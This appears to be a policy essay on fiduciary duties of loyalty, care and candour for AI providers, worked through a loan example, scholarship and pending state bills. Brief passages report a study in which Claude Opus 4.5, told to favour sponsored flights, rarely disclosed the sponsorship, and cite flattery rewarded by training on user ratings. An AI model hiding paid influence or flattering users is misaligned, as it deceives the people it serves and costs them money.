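An assistant can treat every lender equally and still give a borrower bad advice. Doctors, lawyers and trustees owe the people they serve more than equal treatment. They must put those people's interests first, and several scholars want AI providers to owe users a similar duty.

A trustee managing an orphan's inheritance illustrates the reasons for the duty. The child depends on him because she cannot look after the money herself. He has wide discretion, since no will can specify which shares to buy in ten years' time. He also knows far more than she does about where the money goes, so she might never find out if he put it into his brother's failing company.

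*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) describes two justifications for fiduciary duties. The more common one is that clients are vulnerable, so someone who accepts power over another person's body, money or secrets must not use it for their own benefit. The other is economic. A client cannot write a contract that covers every decision an expert might face, and checking each decision would take the expertise the client is paying for. A broad duty fills the gaps in the contract and lets a court review the expert's conduct afterwards.

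The main fiduciary duties are loyalty, care and confidentiality. Loyalty bars the adviser from profiting at the client's expense or favouring someone else. Care requires competence, and confidentiality limits what the adviser may do with the client's secrets. Each profession has its own detailed versions of these duties. A trustee, for instance, must invest prudently and keep the trust's property separate from his own.

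Courts can also recognise new kinds of fiduciary. The legal scholar Ethan Leib, quoted on the privacy law blog TeachPrivacy, calls the concept "open, flexible, and adaptable to new kinds of relationships". According to Benthall and Shekman, a court may look at whether someone cultivates trust, holds themselves out as an expert and gives advice that the other person relies on. Carrier status also depends on how a business holds itself out, but the test is whether it offers to serve everyone. A company that advertises its assistant as a knowledgeable helper for all could be holding itself out in both ways.

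### Balkin's information fiduciaries

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, applied these ideas to technology companies in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016). In the abstract, Balkin describes an information fiduciary as someone who takes on special duties because of a relationship with another person. Balkin had in mind social networks, search engines and services like Uber. People cannot easily avoid these companies or see what they do with the information they collect.

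Balkin (2020), in *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy*, added that the duties must "run with the data", so a company could share a user's information only with others who accepted the same obligations. An AI provider could not give the woman's account of her debts to a data broker who was free to sell it to lenders. Balkin would also require the government to get a warrant for information that people entrust to such a company. American courts have often held that people lose constitutional protection for what they hand to a business, so a warrant requirement could matter to users whose chats the police want to read.

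Lina Khan and David Pozen, the best-known critics of the idea, agree in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that the large platforms do harm but doubt that fiduciary duties would cure it. One of their objections is that company directors already owe duties to the company and its shareholders, so a director of Facebook would have to betray one side if users' interests and profits conflicted. The LPE Project's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* quotes their charge that the proposal would work only by "undercutting directors' duties to shareholders", undermining the principles of fiduciary law, or both.

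Balkin replies that duties to users are "fully consistent" with those that managers owe shareholders. Andrew Tuch, a law professor who made the same argument for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, thinks Khan and Pozen misread corporate law. Directors may pursue profit only within the law. A ban on dumping waste in a river does not force a factory's directors to betray its shareholders, even though dumping would be cheaper. A legal duty to users would limit directors in the same way, which answers the legal objection.

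Their practical objection is stronger. A company that earns its money from advertising has a conflict of interest in its main business, whereas a doctor may feel tempted by a drug company's gifts but earns most of her income from treating patients. Tuch points out that asset managers owe their clients loyalty while also having shareholders to satisfy. But an asset manager's clients pay it, and its fees usually rise with the value of their investments. People who use the free version of an assistant pay nothing, and advertisers pay more when those people buy.

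Balkin accepts that fiduciary duties would "transform existing business models", so the disagreement is largely about how strictly courts would apply them. Strict courts would force companies to give up some profitable practices, but if courts were lenient, Khan and Pozen would be right to fear that the fiduciary label would reassure the public and make stronger regulation less likely. *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, an article sympathetic to the idea, accepts that lawmakers have to decide how strong the rules should be.

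Balkin has always proposed loyalty duties alongside other rules. Balkin (2018), in *Free Speech Is a Triangle*, argued that basic internet services should be open to all and that social media companies should be fiduciaries. By 2020 Balkin also wanted stronger antitrust law and requirements that platforms let other companies' applications connect to theirs and let regulators inspect their algorithms. In return, platforms would keep some of their legal immunity for what users post. AI providers have a weaker claim to that immunity because their own models write the answers, so a legislature would have less to offer them.

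Judges have shown little interest in creating the duty. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge noted in the LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* that no court had identified an information fiduciary. He thinks the idea is useful as a model for statutes.

### Three versions for AI

Benthall and Shekman wrote a guide for designers whose companies already owe fiduciary duties, and took no position on which other companies should. In their procedure, the designer first decides what activity the system is for and then whose interests it serves, which for a loan adviser would be the borrower's and not the lender's. Technical design comes next. The designer works out what is in the borrower's interest, perhaps with machine learning, and how to combine interests if there are many borrowers. The duty of loyalty means making the system pursue those interests, and the duty of care means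 following the accepted standards of the field.

The procedure suits a system with a single purpose. A general assistant may discuss a loan, a divorce and a recipe in the same conversation, and each calls for a different standard. Its provider would have to recognise when the woman's chat had turned into financial advice and apply the stricter standard from that point.

Erickson bases the duty on how companies design assistants. A company that makes its assistant sound attentive and offer opinions invites people to treat the assistant as an adviser, so the company should accept an adviser's responsibilities. One objection is that nobody expects loyalty from a hammer. Erickson replies that a hammer does not guide people in every part of their lives, and that the company would owe the duty in any case, not the software. Another objection is that the duty is impractical. Erickson replies that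 law firms and medical offices could have made the same complaint.

The comparison with law firms is hasty, because a lawyer has perhaps a few dozen clients and knows their names. The argument from design would also let a company avoid fiduciary duties. It could make its assistant sound colder and then claim that it had never posed as an adviser, even though the woman would still rely on the assistant's answer about the loan.

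Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, gives the fullest account of why providers might owe users fiduciary duties. Providers control how an assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes. Users cannot check whether those choices serve them, and they come to rely on the assistant as they tell it more. This power and reliance are not enough to make a provider a fiduciary, because employers also have power over people who depend on them and are not their fiduciaries. Lange argues that a provider must also give an *undertaking*, a promise to act in the user's interest, and that it does so by building an assistant that seems to be on the user's side. Lange adds that fiduciary law can enforce this promise even if the written terms deny it.

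Courts may give the written terms more weight than that. Judge Rakoff relied partly on the privacy policy a defendant had accepted when he refused to treat the defendant's conversations with Claude as privileged.

Lange divides the provider's obligations into loyalty, care, candour and good faith. A conflict of interest breaches loyalty even if nobody suffers from it. A trustee who invests trust money in her own venture breaches her duty even if the venture succeeds. A fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if possible. If not, she must neutralise it so that it does not affect her judgement, and if that fails she must stop the activity. A provider that took money from lenders could eliminate the conflict by refusing the money, or try to neutralise it by separating its advertising staff from the people who train the model and letting outsiders review the training. If neither worked, it would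 have to stop recommending loans.

Lange is more concerned about *engagement*, the time people spend with an assistant. If a company trains its model to keep people coming back, its commercial interest is built into the model's behaviour. Separating the staff will not remove it, so the company would have to stop training the model that way. Lange views training on users' ratings differently. A thumbs-up is an imperfect sign that an answer helped, so relying on it is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company learns that the ratings reward flattery and does not fix the problem because doing so would reduce engagement.

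The duty of care would require a provider to look for harm that users cannot see. Someone whose delusions grow over weeks of conversation may notice nothing, but the provider could find the pattern across many users' records. A provider that could look but does not would breach the duty, even if it could have done nothing about the harm. Lange admits that this duty also gives the provider a reason to watch people more closely. A provider might avoid the duty by designing its system so that it cannot see the evidence, so Lange would allow such a design only if the real reason was to protect privacy.

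A duty of candour would require providers to tell users about important changes, give reasons and allow time to adjust. Lange cites a study of users of Replika, an AI companion app. After an unannounced update changed how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in an online community of users rose about fivefold. OpenAI would have broken this duty when it abruptly removed GPT-4o in August 2025, though a few months' notice would have satisfied it.

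The weak point of Lange's theory is that it covers only assistants that people use over weeks or months, because reliance takes time to grow. A general assistant that remembers its user easily qualifies. But a first-time user may ask one question about a loan and act on the reply. If a lender had paid the provider to influence that reply, the payment would harm her as much as it would harm a regular user, and a statute would have to protect both.

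### One loan under four regimes

Suppose again that the woman asks an assistant to find her a loan. The lender charging 14 percent pays the provider $240 for each borrower. The credit union's 10 percent loan would save her about $970 in interest, but the credit union pays the provider nothing. The table compares four sets of rules a legislature might adopt.

| Regime | What the provider must do | What the provider may still do |
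|---|---|---|
| Carriage | Serve her on the same terms as other users; offer the credit union the same paid placement | Recommend the 14 percent loan because the lender paid |
| Disclosure | Tell her that the lender paid | Recommend the 14 percent loan anyway |
| Narrow ban on conflicts | Keep payments from influencing recommendations | Give careless advice; refuse to discuss debt |
| Full loyalty | Give competent advice in her interest; keep her information confidential | Turn her away; charge a high price |

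Of the four, only carriage obliges the provider to serve her at all. Under a disclosure rule, she saves the $970 if she reads the warning and calls a credit union, but nothing if she assumes that a paid recommendation is probably still a good one.

The narrow ban does not depend on her vigilance. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a version drafted for state legislatures. It would bar a company from using a person's chats to decide whether to show her an advertisement, what to advertise or how to present it. Its definition of an advertisement is broad enough to include a paid recommendation inside the reply, so the provider could not use her question to recommend a lender that paid it. But the draft might not cover a provider that recommended its own loans, because no other company would be paying it.

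Full loyalty would require the provider to consider more than the interest rate. If she took the credit union's loan over three years instead of five, she would pay about $1,290 in interest instead of $2,200. But her monthly payment would rise from $170 to $258, and she might not be able to afford it. To advise her properly, the assistant would have to ask about her income. It might also have to tell her not to borrow, for example if she was likely to run up debt on her cards again.

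In this example, moving from the 14 percent loan to the three-year loan would save her about $1,880 in total. The ban on conflicts could save her just over half of that without requiring a court to decide what was best for her. A full duty of loyalty could save her the rest if the provider gave good advice. But fiduciaries can usually choose their clients. A provider that feared lawsuits over bad advice might stop discussing personal debt, and the woman would then save nothing. A legislature that wanted loyal advice to be widely available would need to combine the duty of loyalty with some duty to serve, or protect providers that had taken reasonable care.

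### Users against users

The company that advises the woman may also provide the lender's chat window and help the lender write letters to borrowers who miss payments. A law firm could not normally act for both sides of a dispute, but a provider with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably do so.

Benthall and Shekman find a partial answer in the law of trusts, where a trustee often has several beneficiaries who want different things. Under the duty of *impartiality*, the trustee need not treat them equally, but must not let self-interest or favouritism influence how their interests are balanced. An AI provider could apply this by making each conversation serve the user in it and keeping what that user reveals secret from the other side. Two copies of a model can argue opposite cases without sharing secrets, which would be difficult for two partners in a law firm.

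Impartiality is harder when one user pays the provider much more than another. The lender may pay thousands of dollars a month for the provider's best model while the woman uses a free one. It seems reasonable for the provider to sell the lender a more capable assistant, just as rich clients can hire better lawyers, but not to sell it influence over the advice the woman gets.

Sometimes a provider cannot serve all its users' interests at once, a problem that Lange leaves for later work. If the credit union had money for only 50 loans and 1,000 users asked about borrowing, loyalty to each user would not settle whom the assistant should tell first, but the telegraph rule of first come, first served would.

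### Harm to other people

A user may also want help that would hurt someone else. If the woman asked a human adviser to overstate her income on the loan application, even a loyal adviser would have to refuse. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) likewise proposes that AI agents be loyal to the user except when an action would break the law.

Lawful requests can still cause harm. A landlord might use an assistant to send a frightening but lawful letter to every tenant who is a day late with the rent. Lawyers write such letters too, but their time is expensive, while an assistant could write thousands in an afternoon. Providers therefore need to keep some freedom to refuse lawful requests, and a loyalty statute should explicitly protect that freedom. Lange would let a provider change an assistant to protect third parties if that was the real reason for the change. This condition is sensible but hard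 to check from outside, as the dispute over Fable 5's limits on AI research showed.

### Who decides what is good for the user

A duty to serve a user's best interests may encourage a company to overrule her. Erickson considers a user who wants advice on buying a vape. A provider with a strict idea of its duty might refuse because vaping is unhealthy. Erickson thinks a fiduciary should be an adviser rather than a moral authority, so the assistant could answer and mention the risks. How far it should go would depend on how severe and likely the harm was and whether it affected anyone else. These considerations are reasonable, but two honest companies could weigh them differently.

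Lange's duty of good faith is aimed at this problem. Suppose a provider decides that people would be better off if its assistant argued with them more. It announces the change in advance, gives its reasons and expects to lose money. The provider has been loyal, careful and candid, yet Lange thinks it has wronged people who had set the assistant up to work differently, because they agreed only to use an assistant and never to let the company improve them. Lange would ask the provider to justify such a change more fully than other changes and, where possible, to let users choose.

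This principle is attractive, but it can conflict with Lange's other duties. With GPT-4o, loyalty and candour would require OpenAI to remove the flattery, while good faith would give it reason to hesitate before changing a personality that people relied on. An optional setting would not resolve the conflict, because the users most harmed by flattery might choose to keep it.

A duty of loyalty carries less risk of paternalism if it mainly prohibits things. A provider can obey a rule against profiting by working against its users without deciding what a good life is for them. The risk grows when a legislature also requires the provider to improve users' welfare.

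### How a court would judge a breach

*Corporate Law's Duty of Data Loyalty* reports that critics find loyalty proposals vague and doubt they can work for companies with so many users. Both complaints have some force, but vagueness is a bigger problem for a duty of care than for a duty of loyalty, because a judge needs a standard to decide whether advice was careless. Trustees have one in the *prudent investor rule*, which grew out of an 1830 Massachusetts decision and now draws on financial theory, but there is no equivalent yet for AI advice.

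A conflict of interest is much easier to prove. A court would have to find only that the lender's money had influenced the recommendation, not that the 14 percent loan was bad for the woman. If the law banned the payments altogether, even proof of influence would be unnecessary. Fiduciary law can also make the adviser give up the profit. The provider would then owe $240 for each borrower, and no one would have to work out what each of them would have done with honest advice.

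Favouritism that comes from training leaves no payment to trace, so a court would need statistical tests and the provider's own records. Lange proposes that providers record why they made decisions that affect users, and let reviewers with no commercial tie to them inspect the training data and publish their findings. Lange presents these measures as good practice inside companies, but a legislature could make some of them compulsory, since without such records a user would have little chance of proving a breach.

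### What operators may not do to users

Providers have published some of their own limits on what operators can make a model do. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude, an operator may restrict Claude to certain subjects or give it another name, but may not turn it against users. Whatever the operator wants, Claude should tell users what it cannot help with so they can look elsewhere. It should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, manipulate users against their interests, or help the operator break consumer protection law.

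OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behaviour, ranks OpenAI's own rules above an operator's instructions and those instructions above a user's requests. An operator can therefore override many of a user's wishes but not OpenAI's rules. In the late 2025 version, OpenAI also promised ChatGPT users further protections, including openness about the important rules behind its models' behaviour. It encouraged, but did not require, operators who use its API to follow the same principles.

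These rules are much weaker than a duty of loyalty. If the woman uses a chat window on the lender's website, Anthropic's rules would let the lender restrict Claude to discussing the lender's own loans. Claude should tell her that it cannot compare other lenders, which would prompt her to look elsewhere, but it need not mention the cheaper credit union. That seems a fair compromise on a website that obviously belongs to a lender, but it would be a poor one in an app advertised as comparing the whole market.

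*AI Agents and the Law* applies a stricter standard to agents that act for a user. If an operator secretly gives the agent instructions that conflict with what the user wants, the user loses part of the benefit of having an agent, and agency law treats that loss as a harm in itself. Lange would divide responsibility according to control, so the provider would answer for how it trained the model and the operator for the instructions it added.

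Publishing a rule also does not guarantee that the model will follow it. When researchers told models to favour sponsored flights, Claude Opus 4.5 rarely disclosed the sponsorship, although Anthropic wants Claude to be honest with users. A user cannot sue to enforce Anthropic's constitution the way a beneficiary can sue a disloyal trustee.

### Bills with a duty of loyalty

North Carolina legislators have tried to make loyalty an enforceable duty for chatbots. Senator Jim Burgin filed the first bill, S624, on 25 March 2025, according to the UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for S 624 (2025-2026)* (2025). *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026) reports that it was still in committee a year later. Burgin then introduced S963, the North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), which went to the Senate rules committee on 4 May 2026. Another senator tried to add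 the same duty to a bill on minors' social media accounts, but that amendment, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Amendment House Bill 301* (2026), is marked as tabled.

Under S963, a company could not design a chatbot or process data in ways that "significantly conflict" with users' best interests. More specifically, the company could not influence users towards results against their interests, and could collect only the information it needed. It would have to respond to emergencies in which a user intends to harm herself or others. If its chatbot offered companionship or long, human-like conversation, it would also have to detect and prevent emotional dependence.

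A provider that steered the woman to the 14 percent loan in exchange for $240 would probably break the rule on influence. But the bill covers almost anyone who offers a chatbot in the state and has either more than $100,000 in yearly revenue or more than 5,000 monthly users. The lender would therefore owe her loyalty too when she used its own chatbot. Under a strict reading, it might have to tell her about the credit union, which people don't expect of a salesman. A better statute would make the duty depend on whether the chatbot presents itself as an independent adviser.

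The bill defines a user's best interests as those affected when she entrusts her data, labour or attention to the company, but it doesn't explain how to tell what serves those interests. The duty to prevent emotional dependence also risks the paternalism that Lange warns about, and a company could hardly fulfil it without monitoring private conversations. Users would have to click through a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of every new interaction, and most would soon stop reading it.

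Few legislators have followed Burgin. Public Citizen's *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots* tracks dozens of state bills, and as of 23 June 2026 it listed only S624 as a duty of loyalty. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that these laws mostly require disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors and plans for handling a crisis, and forbid chatbots from posing as licensed professionals.

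European law comes closer to loyalty in one narrow area. Benthall and Shekman explain that the EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 requires *data intermediaries*, which help people manage and share their data, to act in those people's best interests. An intermediary may use the data only for the service it provides. The rule is workable partly because that service is much narrower than a general assistant's.

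The main American alternative treats a chatbot as a product and makes its provider liable for injuries. *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026) reports that the state's legislators introduced a bill, A5607, on 5 October 2026, based on the draft by Winters and colleagues. The bill was in the Assembly's appropriations committee in mid-November. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) has also published a version for Congress, dated 9 July. It would forbid providers from suggesting that a chatbot's answers are equivalent to those of a certified financial fiduciary.

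Under the New Jersey bill, a provider would be liable for an injury even if it had taken all reasonable care. That is stricter than a fiduciary's duty of care, which allows honest mistakes. But American product liability law usually covers injuries to people and property, not purely financial losses, so it might not help a woman who paid $970 too much for a loan. The bill's limits on using chats for advertising would probably protect her better, because they could stop the lender from paying for the recommendation.
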